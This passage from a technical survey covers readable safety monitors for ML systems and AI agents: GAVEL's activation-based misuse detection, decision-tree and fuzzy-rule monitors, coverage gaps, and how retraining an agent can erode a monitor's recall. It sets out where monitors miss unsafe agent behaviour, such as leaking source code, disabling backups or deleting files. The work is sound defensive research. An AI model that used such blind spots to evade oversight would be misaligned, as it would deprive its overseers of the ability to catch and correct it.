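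The algorithm learned ten rules from 6,127 images. Two predicted mistakes, one for dark city streets on clear nights and the other for city streets on overcast days. The team used the prototypes to write a readable specification of where the network may operate, excluding the conditions in those two rules. They then compared the fuzzy monitor with other monitors, including a decision tree, on new images that met the specification.

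| Mistakes to catch | Monitor | Safety gain (higher is better) | Residual hazard (lower is better) | Availability cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All missed objects | Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| All missed objects | Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |
| Hazardous misses only | Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Hazardous misses only | Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

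In the test on all missed objects, the network missed something in about 41% of the images, since safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.414 for both monitors. The decision tree caught 47% of these mistakes, with a false-positive rate of 35%. The fuzzy monitor caught 4%, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Only about 11 misses counted as hazardous, meaning that the network overlooked a stopped car in the driver's path. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them, but the figures for hazardous misses are imprecise because there were so few.

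Salvi and colleagues nevertheless state that their monitor increased safety more than the alternatives while keeping the network available. Their figures support only the claim about availability, and any monitor that almost never raises an alarm will keep the network available. They attribute the low safety gain to the specification, which had already excluded the worst conditions, but an error rate of 41% still left the monitor a great deal to improve.

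Salvi and colleagues found that the decision tree was also a poor monitor, about as effective as one that raised alarms at random. Two quite different methods therefore did poorly with the same predicates, which suggests that the predicates contain little information about individual mistakes. For example, a network can overlook a small or half-hidden car even in perfect weather.

### Activity inside the network

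A language model can do harm through conversation alone. A monitor that searches the text for dangerous phrases can miss this harm, because the same intention can be worded in many ways. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its predicates from activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word).

GAVEL's predicates describe what the model is doing or what the conversation is about. Examples are "threaten", "build trust", "create content" and "taxation". The team defined 23 of these, which it calls cognitive elements, and built a detector for them as follows:

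1. A language model wrote about 300 short texts for each element. For "threaten", these were threatening sentences. The team calls such a collection an excitation dataset.
2. The team asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations. This produced a clearer signal than simply feeding it the texts.
3. The team trained a small neural network on the recordings. This is a multi-label detector, which means that it gives a separate probability for each element, so that several can be present at once.
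4. The team used separate conversations to set a threshold for each element. In most of the experiments, an element counts as present if its probability has passed the threshold anywhere in the conversation.

Engineers can then combine the elements with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or clicking harmful links, is:

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

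"Click or enter" and "provide or give" are instructions to a person, and "personal information" is a topic. Suppose a user asks the model for an email that urges customers to click a link. With invented probabilities, and 0.5 as the threshold for every element, the calculation would go like this:

| Element | Highest probability in the conversation | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Create content | 0.94 | yes |
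| Click or enter | 0.91 | yes |
| Provide or give | 0.22 | no |
| Personal information | 0.35 | no |

One of the three elements in the bracket is present, which is enough to satisfy the bracket. "Create content" is also present, so the rule fires. If the user had asked only how links in emails work, "create content" would probably have stayed below its threshold, and the rule would not have fired however often the model mentioned clicking.

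The elements do not have to occur together. If the model drafts a newsletter and, twenty messages later, tells the user which button to click, that also satisfies the formula. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that a shorter window is possible, though the rule might then miss a scam that develops slowly.

The team tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each, a language model generated 100 test conversations with misuse and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. The monitored model was Mistral-7B, which is small and open. The table shows averages over the nine kinds. The recall figures were calculated from the published accuracy figures and may be off by a point or two.

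| Detector | What it examines | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | activations, by element | 92% | under 1% |
| Classifier for whole kinds of misuse | activations | 91% | 7% |
| CAST | activations, along one direction per kind of misuse | 79% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | text | 89% | 3% |
| Moderation tool (OpenAI) | text | 38% | under 1% |
| Perspective (Google) | text | 12% | 2% |

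The classifier for whole kinds of misuse is the most useful comparison because it used the same type of activations as GAVEL. Its recall was about the same, but it raised many more false alarms, including on 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. Splitting misuse into elements therefore seems to have improved precision but not recall. The low recall of the OpenAI and Google tools is less informative because their makers designed them for toxic or otherwise prohibited content, not scams.

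The team also gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, a description of each kind of misuse and asked it to judge the text. GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL when the misuse was obvious from the text, but when a model worked subtle self-promotion into medical advice, GAVEL caught 73% of cases and GPT-4 caught 24%. Activations seem to help most when the misuse is hard to detect from the text.

GAVEL's false-positive rate was higher on ordinary conversations. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of those from one public collection and 0.8% of those from another. If one conversation in 1,000 involved misuse and recall stayed at 92%, precision would be about 1% at the first rate and 10% at the second. The rates also varied between the team's own experiments. In a comparison of activation types, the same method wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless conversations related to racism and 14% of those related to online shopping,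 but it flagged almost none of either in the main test.

### Can a person read the rules?

The case for readable monitors has roughly three steps, each dependent on the one before: a person can read a rule, can tell from reading it when it will fire, and can therefore find the unsafe behaviour it would miss.

Some evidence supports the claim that people can read the rules. In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 10 practitioners, who had all worked on machine-learning systems for more than a year, to rate two monitors in four scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5. One monitor used rules from AutoSpec, the team's tool for revising existing rules with labelled runs. The other was a language model that classified runs as safe or unsafe.

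| Question | Rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is it to understand the decision? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy would it be to improve the monitor? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Would you trust it in production? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The rules received the higher rating in 101 of 120 comparisons, and the other 19 were ties. The gap was widest for ease of improvement. Participants could propose exact edits to a rule, but they doubted that changing the classifier's instructions would fix one error without causing others.

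These ratings measure how well people felt they understood a decision after the fact. For each scenario, Ma and colleagues showed participants the trace, the correct label and each monitor's explanation. Participants did not have to predict whether a rule would fire on a new trace or identify unsafe behaviour that the rules missed. High trust ratings could even be a problem if participants had not noticed gaps in the rules.

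Rules also become harder to read as their number grows. A tree that tests ten conditions on every path has 1,024 leaves. Cluitmans's final tree for predicting collisions had 415 nodes. A reader can easily follow one path through such a tree to understand a single verdict. But to learn everything that the tree classifies as safe, they would have to examine and combine all the paths that end in that verdict.

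Tests that combine several measurements, as Cluitmans proposed, can make a tree smaller. For example, a simple controller for balancing a pole on a cart needs only one test: push right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular speed is above zero. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) used trees of this kind to imitate controllers for simple simulated tasks. Its trees were soft, meaning that each test gives a probability of taking each branch. But the trees that landed a simulated spacecraft used weighted sums of eight measurements, which are much harder to interpret than a sum of two.

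Ding and colleagues also tried to make the tests more readable by keeping only the measurement with the largest weight in each, but this made some of the trees perform much worse. In the pole task, a tree with three levels of tests had matched the original controller's choice 94.5% of the time and scored 500 points per attempt. After the change, it matched 50% of the time, no better than guessing between left and right, and scored about 43 points. Trees grown with single-measurement tests from the start might do better, but this result shows that a readable approximation of a tree can behave quite differently from the original.

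### Does reading a rule show when it will fire?

Someone reading a rule usually sees a predicate's name but not the code that the monitor runs. For example, *is_into_wettable_object* checks whether an object is on a hand-written list, though its name suggests a judgement about whether water would damage the object. If the list omits the kitchen sink, the rule will stop the agent from pouring water into the sink, and nothing in the rule's text would lead a reader to expect this.

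The code can also cover less than its name implies. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a predicate called *net_call*, which is meant to detect network access but does not fire when a script reaches the network by starting another program. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they had a language model write rules to protect sensitive files. Some of the predicates matched only the files and folders named in the examples and missed similar ones. In another case, the generated code did not treat a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat.

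An engineer can deal with these problems by reading the code of each predicate as well as the rule. This is more work, but lists and short functions are still readable. The fuzzy driving rules are harder to check. Their prototypes are easy to picture, but membership falls gradually with distance from the prototype and never reaches zero. The rule's prediction also depends on learned weights for all the conditions. A reader therefore has to calculate whether an image slightly brighter than the prototype would trigger an alarm.

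GAVEL presents a more serious difficulty, because its predicates are the outputs of a neural classifier. Anyone can understand its rule for tax scams, "threaten AND taxation". But "threaten" is true whenever the classifier's output passes a threshold, and no one can tell from the weights which sentences will cause that. A stern but accurate warning about a late tax return might count as a threat, and the only way to find out is to test it. GAVEL's predicates therefore have the same opacity that leads engineers to avoid neural monitors, even though the rules that combine them are readable.

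GAVEL is still easier to inspect than a single classifier for "scam". When a rule fires, an engineer can see which elements were present and which tokens triggered them, and can then test or retrain the detector on those elements. This is less useful when GAVEL misses a threat, because there may be no element above its threshold to investigate.

Even the readable version of a rule can differ from the one the program uses. Rozenfeld and colleagues give the phishing rule both as a formula and in plain words. The plain version includes the instruction "grant", but the formula has "provide or give" instead, although "grant or approve" is a separate element on their list. A reader of the plain version would expect an alarm if the model drafted an email asking someone to grant remote access to a computer, but under the formula that instruction alone would not be enough to trigger one.

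### Can a reader find the gaps?

A reader who fully understands a rule set, including the code of every predicate, can work out whether any given run would trigger an alarm. To find a gap, they must also think of an unsafe run that would not trigger one, and the rules don't list such runs. For example, Rule B for the coding agent protects only credentials, so sending out confidential source code triggers no alarm. A reader who has never considered that source code can be confidential can read the rule many times without noticing this gap.

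Reading the rules can still reveal general gaps. An engineer reading the nine rules in NEXUS can see that none of them concerns the purpose of a task, and could predict the poor result on AgentHarm without running the test. Reading a neural monitor's weights would not reveal such a gap. Readable rules therefore make it easier to check for a danger someone already has in mind, but they do not guarantee that anyone will think of the right dangers.

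The tests in a learned tree may not show what makes a system dangerous, because different trees can fit the same data about equally well. If the top test concerns administrator rights, an engineer might look for gaps among other commands that need them, but an equally good tree might have begun with a different test. In the example log, the test for administrator rights reduced the weighted impurity to 0.108. If a test for changes to system settings had reduced it to 0.109, a few different labels could have put that test first, and many of the tests below might have changed too.

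To measure how much this matters for their soft trees, Ding and colleagues trained several on the same recordings of a spacecraft-landing controller, with the same settings each time. The trees matched the controller's choices about 85% of the time, with little variation between trees. The team then compared the weights in the trees' tests, using a distance that is 0 when two trees have identical tests. The average distance was 0.50 between two trained trees and 0.92 between a trained tree and a random one.

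The controller in this task was a set of hand-written rules, so the team could also compare the trained trees with the rules they were imitating. The average distance was 0.84, almost as large as the distance to a random tree. A tree can therefore predict a system's behaviour fairly well even when its tests have little in common with the system's own.

These trees imitated controllers and did not act as monitors. Their training also involves more randomness than the greedy method, which normally produces the same tree from the same data. But a monitor's reader faces a similar problem when new runs or corrected labels lead to a different tree. Each tree still shows accurately how that monitor reaches its verdicts. An engineer who wants to learn about the dangers themselves could train several trees on different samples of the log and give more weight to the tests that recur.

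## Coverage and the kinds of gap in it

An engineer who finds one unsafe run that the rules miss still doesn't know how large the coverage gap is or what causes it. Engineers often give a figure for a monitor's "coverage", but they use the word for at least three different quantities.

### Three quantities called coverage

A rule's coverage is the share of all runs that satisfy its conditions, whether or not the rule labels them correctly. A rule can therefore cover many runs and mislabel most of them. *Decision Rules* notes that adding conditions usually makes a rule more accurate but lowers its coverage.

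Some safety engineers also use the term "coverage" for recall, the share of unsafe runs that the monitor flags. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, use it for a stricter measure, the share of impending crashes that a monitor detects and prevents.

The third quantity is the share of possible situations that the data represent. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed measuring this in *Situation coverage* for testing robots, which can face a wide range of situations without close supervision. The measure also applies to the log a monitor learns from. Suppose a coding agent works on 5 types of project and does 4 kinds of task, which makes 20 situations. The table compares three invented monitors, each with its own log of 1,000 runs, 120 of them unsafe.

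| Monitor and log | Rule coverage | Recall on the log | Situation coverage of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the 700 runs that install software, 36 of them unsafe; log has 19 of the 20 situations | 70% | 30% | 95% |
| Flags exactly the 120 unsafe runs; log has 19 of the 20 situations | 12% | 100% | 95% |
| Flags exactly the 120 unsafe runs; log has only web projects | 12% | 100% | 20% |

The monitor in the top row matches most runs and has a broad log, but it misses 84 of the 120 unsafe runs. The other two monitors have 100% recall and low rule coverage, which is what an engineer should want when few runs are unsafe. The bottom row is the most misleading, because its recall was measured only on web projects and is no evidence about the other 16 situations.

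Real systems have far more than 20 situations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts them by multiplying the number of possible values of each factor that matters, so d factors give |Ω₁| × |Ω₂| × … × |Ω_d| combinations, where |Ωᵢ| is the number of values factor i can take. A coding agent with 10 kinds of task, 8 tools, 6 kinds of data, 5 levels of permission and 4 operating environments has 9,600 combinations, and a log of 1,000 runs can contain at most about 10% of them. Some combinations are impossible and others make no difference to the agent's behaviour, so the number that matters is smaller, but someone has to decide which ones to merge.

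A log can also contain every situation in the wrong proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) criticises methods that check training data against a structured list of everything the system may encounter, because they can miss this problem. If the log has equal numbers of runs from all 20 situations, but nine in ten real runs are web projects, the recall measured on the log may differ a good deal from the recall in use. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies two checks, based on objectives set by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The first is whether the data are representative, meaning that each parameter has the right distribution. The second is whether they are complete, meaning that all relevant combinations of parameters appear often enough. The order matters because correcting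 a distribution requires new data, which changes the mix of combinations and invalidates any earlier check for completeness.

Engineers can also measure how much of the data their own categories describe. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) cites two measures that De Gelder and colleagues devised for self-driving cars. The first is the share of the car's intended operating conditions that appears in recorded drives, and the second is the share of recorded driving that fits a catalogue of defined scenarios. For a coding agent, a low figure on the second measure would mean that the agent often does things outside the defined categories, which hand-written rules are unlikely to anticipate.

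### Why gaps are hard to see in a tree

In a rule set, the runs that no rule matches are easy to identify. Rules A and B leave 884 of the 1,000 runs in the example log to the default verdict, so an engineer knows where to look for missed runs. A decision tree leaves no run unmatched, because its leaves cover every possible case, as MLRL-BOOMER's *Conceptual Framework* points out. If each path counts as a rule, every tree has a rule coverage of 100%, whatever its recall.

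The missed runs in a tree are inside leaves marked "safe". The administrator-rights tree from the example log, with no further tests below its left-over runs, has three leaves:

| Leaf | Runs | Unsafe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights, user did not approve | 80 | 76 | unsafe |
| Administrator rights, user approved | 20 | 4 | safe |
| No administrator rights | 900 | 40 | safe |

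The tree's last leaf contains 40 of its 44 missed runs. If the tree is printed without the counts, this leaf seems to show that runs without administrator rights are safe. Even with the counts, the leaf looks reliable, because 96% of its runs are safe.

Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, found the same pattern when they trained trees on 26 data sets in which one class was rarer than the other. On average, the trees misclassified 41.4% of rare-class cases and 10.1% of common-class cases, and the rare class had the higher error rate in every data set. Yet leaves marked with the common class were usually more reliable, with 13.8% of their predictions wrong compared with 33.9% for leaves marked with the rare class. Someone who judged a monitor for rare unsafe behaviour by how often each verdict was right would therefore worry about its false alarms and overlook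 the unsafe behaviour it missed.

One reason for the imbalance is that the learning algorithm is designed to minimise total errors, so it predicts the common class when the evidence doesn't favour either. Another is that the few rare cases in the training data may not include every variety, and the algorithm can't learn the missing ones.

Miss rates varied widely around the averages. The decision trees missed 84.4% of the rare class in a shellfish data set, where it made up 8.7% of cases, but only 5.7% in a forest data set, where it made up 14.8%. They had about 270 training cases for the shellfish data and about 64,000 for the forest data, which probably explains part of the difference. The share of unsafe runs in a log is therefore a poor guide to how many of them a tree will miss.

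A leaf can even be marked "safe" when no run has ever reached it. The tree-growing program C4.5 creates a branch for every possible value of an attribute, including values that don't occur in the group being split. If it splits a group by operating system and the group contains no Windows runs, it still creates a Windows leaf and gives it the group's most common verdict. That leaf looks like any other unless the engineer prints the number of runs behind it.

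### Four causes of missed runs

Suppose the engineer wants to know why Rules A and B miss 48 unsafe runs, and grows a decision tree on the same log to look for rules that the monitor lacks. The breakdown, like the log, is invented.

| Cause | Missed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No predicate describes the danger | 20 | The agent does a different task from the one the user requested |
| The behaviour is too rare to earn a rule | 15 | The agent disables a backup |
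| The alarm comes too late | 8 | The agent has already deleted the files |
| The run is in a mixed leaf | 5 | The agent edits a shared configuration file, which is usually harmless |

### No predicate describes the danger

The 20 runs in this group look safe in the engineer's table. The table records the commands the agent ran but not what the user asked, so a run that updated the wrong customer's records has the same entries as one that updated the right customer's. Any rule or tree built from those columns must therefore classify both runs the same way.

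Collecting more runs would not help. A log ten times as long would contain about 200 such runs, but each would still have the same entries as many safe ones. A more powerful learning algorithm would not help either, because it would be trained on the same columns.

An engineer can test for this cause by grouping runs whose entries are all identical. If a group contains both labels, the predicates cannot separate its safe runs from its unsafe ones. If no group does, the predicates may still be inadequate, because a run's combination of entries may be unique for an irrelevant reason. For example, if an unsafe run is the only run with exactly 37 steps, a learning algorithm could isolate it by testing for 37 steps, but that test would be useless on new runs.

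### The behaviour is too rare to earn a rule

The next 15 runs consist of five kinds of behaviour, with three runs of each. One kind is disabling a backup. The table has a column for it, but the learning algorithm can't make it a rule because each leaf needs at least five runs.

The engineer had good reason for this limit, because rules that rest on few cases are wrong more often than rules that rest on many. Researchers call this the problem of small disjuncts, where a disjunct is a single rule in a rule set or a single leaf of a tree. In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Weiss studies the problem on 30 data sets and measures a disjunct's size by the number of training cases it classifies correctly.

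One of these datasets contained voting records. An unpruned tree had about 50 leaves, 45 of which had a size below 10. The overall error rate on test data was 6.9%, but leaves of size 0 to 4 accounted for 73% of the errors and only 5.1% of the correct classifications.

To compare data sets, Weiss summarised this imbalance in a single number called error concentration. The calculation adds disjuncts from smallest to largest and tracks the cumulative shares of all errors and of all correct classifications. If the two shares rise together, the error concentration is 0. It is 1 if the smallest disjuncts contain all the errors and no correct classifications, and −1 if the largest do. Error concentration averaged 0.471 for trees grown by C4.5 and 0.445 for rule sets learned by RIPPER. It was positive for all 30 trees and for 28 of the rule sets.

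Some small disjuncts describe real but rare behaviour, while others reflect mistakes in the data. If a reviewer wrongly marked three similar runs as unsafe, those runs would look just like three in which the agent did disable a backup. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* found that, in domains with rare cases, wrong labels, wrong measurements, missing attributes and small training sets can make small disjuncts more error-prone than large ones. In Weiss's later experiments, random errors in the labels greatly increased the number of leaves in unpruned trees.

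Class imbalance also contributes to the concentration of errors in small disjuncts. Weiss trained trees on 26 data sets, once with their natural mix of classes and once with equal numbers of both classes. Balancing the classes reduced the average error concentration from 0.496 to 0.396. Small disjuncts more often predict the rare class, and those predictions are more likely to be wrong because fewer cases belong to that class. Weiss and Provost found that leaves predicting the rare class were based on an average of 8.8 training cases, compared with 27.4 for leaves predicting the common class.

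Pruning removes most small disjuncts and moves their cases into larger leaves. In the voting data, it reduced the average number of leaves from 48 to 10, and the overall error rate fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Across all 30 data sets, the improvement was smaller, from 18.4% to 17.5%, and the larger leaves became less accurate. When Weiss counted only the largest leaves, which together covered half of the training cases, the error rate was 12.9% with pruning and 11.4% without. In the example log, pruning would move the runs with disabled backups into a large "safe" leaf, where three unsafe runs would hardly change the percentages. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that if all classes but one are rare, C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single leaf that assigns every case to the common class.

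Weiss's error rates count false alarms and missed unsafe runs equally, but the difference matters for a monitor. If a rule set flags a case whenever any rule fires, a small rule with the verdict "unsafe" can cause false alarms but cannot cause a missed run. Setting a minimum rule size prevents some of these false alarms but makes the monitor miss rare dangers. The error rates therefore do not show that a safety engineer should discard small rules.

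More data would help with the 15 runs, but some dangers would still be too rare to learn. A log of 10,000 runs would contain about 30 with a disabled backup, which is enough for a rule. It would probably also contain one or two examples of dangers absent from the shorter log, which is too few. Weiss's results are consistent with this. When the training data increased ninefold, the average error rate fell from 23.4% to 18.4%, while the error concentration rose from 0.347 to 0.471. The trees had learned the common patterns well, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from small leaves.

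The learning procedure can leave even fewer examples of rare behaviour to learn from. Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck (2023) point out in *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* that separate-and-conquer algorithms have less statistical support for their later rules, because fewer cases remain. Dividing a log among several learners has a similar effect, discussed in the section on rules learned from separate parts of the data.

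### The alarm comes too late

In another 8 runs, a rule fired only after the damage was done. These runs count as missed in the log because a runtime monitor is supposed to prevent harm.

Rules that join conditions with "and" are prone to firing late, because they cannot fire until every condition has been met. Rule A fires once a run has both deleted files and touched folders outside the project. If the agent deletes the user's only copy of a file at step 7 and first opens an outside folder at step 12, the rule fires five steps after the loss. In general, if the conditions are first met at steps t₁, t₂ and so on, the alarm comes at the largest of these. To prevent harm at step h, the alarm must come by step h − r, where r is the number of steps needed to stop the agent.

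Some hazards arise faster than the system can respond. In their driving study, Terrosi and colleagues allowed two seconds for their monitor to detect a hazard and stop the car. The car travels about 28 metres in that time at its top speed of 50 km/h. An obstacle that comes into view 15 metres ahead is therefore a miss at that speed, even if the monitor detects it immediately.

An engineer could make Rule A fire earlier by dropping the condition about outside folders, but the monitor would then flag every run that deletes a file. For an audit monitor, late alarms are as useful as any others, so the 8 runs would count as caught, raising recall from 60% to 67% with the same rules and log.

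### The run is in a mixed leaf

The last 5 runs are in a leaf that contains both safe and unsafe runs, which no available test can separate reliably. In all 40 runs in this leaf, the agent edited a configuration file that other teams also use. In 6 of them, the edit was unsafe because it broke another team's software. Rule A had already flagged one of these for a different reason, so 5 remain in the coverage gap. Neither rule had flagged any of the 34 safe runs.

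The predicates are informative here, unlike for the 20 runs that no predicate describes. In this leaf 15% of the runs are unsafe, compared with 5.4% of all the runs that Rules A and B leave unflagged. A tree would still mark the leaf "safe", because most of its runs are. Elkan explains that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, so they in effect predict "unsafe" only when its probability exceeds 0.5. This threshold is right only if missing an unsafe run and raising a false alarm are equally bad.

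To find the threshold for other costs, let p be the share of unsafe runs in the leaf, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the expected costs for each run are:

- Flagging it: (1 − p) × F
- Not flagging it: p × M

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any leaf where more than 1/11, or about 9.1%, of runs are unsafe. This leaf qualifies at 15%. Without Rule A, ignoring its 6 unsafe runs would be as bad as 60 false alarms, while flagging the leaf would raise 34. Rule A already catches one of the six, so flagging the leaf would prevent five misses, equivalent to 50 false alarms, which still outweighs the 34 it would raise. The monitor's recall would rise from 60% to 64%, and its precision would fall from 62% to 50%.

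At these costs, "safe" is the better default verdict only because Rules A and B remove enough unsafe runs to bring the rate among the rest down to 5.4%, which is below the threshold. In the whole log, 12% of runs are unsafe, which is above it. Without any rules, flagging all 1,000 runs would cost 880 units and flagging none would cost 1,200.

The threshold also strengthens the case for small rules. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a rule is worth adding when more than about one in eleven of its additional alarms is correct. A rule based on three runs with disabled backups could therefore be worth adding even if most of its additional alarms were false.

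Elkan criticises a published cost table for bank loans that assigned a cost of 0 to refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 to refusing a good customer. The bank keeps its money in both cases, so both refusals should have the same entry. The same mistake is easy to make with a monitor. If the cost of a false alarm is the reviewer's time, a correct alarm has that cost too. Flagging then costs F for every run, and the threshold becomes F / M, or 1/10 in the example. The difference is small here, but if a miss costs only twice as much as a review, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

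Mistakes can also be more serious at some leaves than at others. Elkan notes that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate. For a coding agent, an engineer might decide that missing an unsafe run on a live customer database is as bad as raising 1,000 false alarms. A leaf for such runs should then trigger an alarm if more than one run in 1,001 is unsafe.

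One reason a leaf's estimate of p can be wrong is that the training data may contain a larger share of unsafe runs than the agent produces in use, as in STARLA's balanced data. Weiss and Provost correct for this with an oversampling ratio o, which is the ratio of unsafe to safe runs in the training data divided by the same ratio in use. For a leaf with u unsafe and s safe training runs, the corrected unsafe share is u / (u + o × s). If an engineer trained on equal numbers but the ratio in use was 120 to 880, o would be 7.3. A leaf with 6 unsafe and 10 safe training runs would then have an uncorrected unsafe share of 37.5% and a corrected share of 7.6%, which is below the threshold of 1/11. Across the 26 data sets, using the corrected shares to label the leaves of trees grown on balanced data lowered the error rate by a relative 10.6%.

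The other reason is that small leaves give unreliable estimates. A common remedy is the Laplace estimate, (u + 1) / (n + 2), where u is the number of unsafe runs in the leaf and n is the total number of runs. It moves extreme values towards one half, so 3 unsafe runs out of 3 become 80% rather than 100%. But 0 out of 3 becomes 20%, which is above the threshold of 1/11, so the monitor would flag a leaf that had never contained an unsafe run. It would flag every all-safe leaf with fewer than 9 runs, and an empty leaf gets an estimate of 50%. This is defensible as caution about situations that are rare in the log, but a tree with many small leaves could produce many false alarms. For the 40-run leaf, the Laplace estimate is 17%, close to the raw 15%, though the true share could still be on either side of the threshold. Statistical bounds on the miss rate, which a later section explains, account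 for this uncertainty.

### Coverage depends on the monitored system

These figures describe the monitor together with the agent that produced the log. If the developers retrain the agent, it may make different mistakes, and the same rules may catch a different share of them. The earlier calculation of how precision falls as unsafe runs become rarer assumed that recall stays at 60%. Terrosi and colleagues tested this kind of assumption with a simulated car.

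A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car, converting sensor data directly into driving commands. The monitor was a program with no learned parts. It used lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, to track objects ahead and estimate their relative speed, and it triggered emergency braking when an object was too close for the car to stop in time. Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of training, called C1 to C5, and left the monitor unchanged.

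They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The scenarios combined 150 trips, each with a different starting point, with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The car first made each trip without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. The team recorded the network's actions and replayed them with the monitor switched on. The monitor could apply the brakes only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, and any earlier alert counted as a false alarm. Without this restriction, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the team could not have told whether the monitor would have handled it. The first run also showed what happened without the alarm, which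 nobody could observe in Cluitmans.

These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

The monitor made every version safer. The final network was also the safest by itself, but the monitor prevented a much smaller share of its crashes. With the monitor on, the car crashed slightly more often under C5 than under C2, and the same reversal occurred at every level of traffic:

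| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Share prevented, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 | Change with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

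The reversal also occurred between two consecutive versions. With twice the pedestrians, C4 was slightly safer than C3 without the monitor (0.64 crashes per km against 0.68), but less safe with it (0.218 against 0.204). But further training from C4 to C5 made the car safer both with and without the monitor at every level of traffic. With the monitor, the crash rate fell most when there were twice the pedestrians, from 0.218 to 0.147 per km.

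Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network learned to handle many situations that had previously required the monitor. Fewer hazards remained, but a larger share of them were too difficult for the monitor. C2 was safer with the monitor because its mistakes happened to be ones the monitor could correct.

The loss of easy hazards accounts for most of the fall in the monitor's success rate, but it does not explain why the car became less safe. In the lightest traffic, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per km under C2 and 0.165 under C5. If the crashes it failed to prevent had stayed at 0.120 per km, its success rate would still have dropped to 59%, but the car would have been no less safe. The car became less safe because the crashes that the monitor could not prevent became more frequent. A diagram by Terrosi and colleagues shows how both changes can occur, with training removing hazards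 that the monitor can handle and adding some that it cannot.

The numbers are specific to a crude car; even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor. The study reports no margins of error, so the 4% increase in the lightest traffic could be due to chance, though the increases at the other levels were larger. The replay method also excluded crashes caused by the monitor itself, such as a collision from behind after unnecessary braking. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

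A monitor's success rate with one network is therefore an unreliable basis for arguing that the system will be safe with another. An engineer who relied on it would multiply the new network's crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent with the old network. With the success rates from C2, this calculation predicts 0.107 crashes per km for C5, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The observed rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the network and the monitor together after every change to the network.

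The same could happen with the coding agent. Suppose retraining eliminates 50 of the 72 unsafe runs that Rules A and B catch, but adds 5 that they miss. The agent now produces 75 unsafe runs in 1,000 instead of 120, so it looks much safer. But the rules now miss 53 unsafe runs instead of 48, and their recall has fallen from 60% to 29%.

Terrosi and colleagues ask whether the effect would be stronger if developers used the monitor's alerts to train the network, since training would then target exactly the hazards the monitor detects. Carmel and Katz did something similar by penalising agents for actions that a decision tree classed as undesirable. Anyone who kept the same tree as a monitor would have to measure its recall again on the retrained agents.

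## Rules for one case, for one region and for all cases

To explain why a monitor flagged one run, an engineer needs a rule that fits that run and others like it, but building a monitor requires rules that work on every run. Analysts learn or check a local rule on only some of the cases, and a global rule on all of them. In the methods below, the analyst chooses the scope. The next section covers situations where the analyst can't choose, because different owners or sites hold parts of the data or because a log is too large for one computer.

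### A rule for a single verdict

When a neural-network monitor flags a run, an engineer can't read the reason from the network's weights, but can vary the details of the run and see when the verdict changes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) turned this idea into a search for rules. An anchor is a rule that the run satisfies and that almost guarantees the verdict, whatever the run's other details.

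Let f be the monitor, x the flagged run, A a rule that x satisfies, and D a distribution of variations on x. The search uses two measures:

- Precision of A = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for a variation z drawn only from those that satisfy A
- Coverage of A = the probability that z satisfies A, for a variation z drawn from all of D

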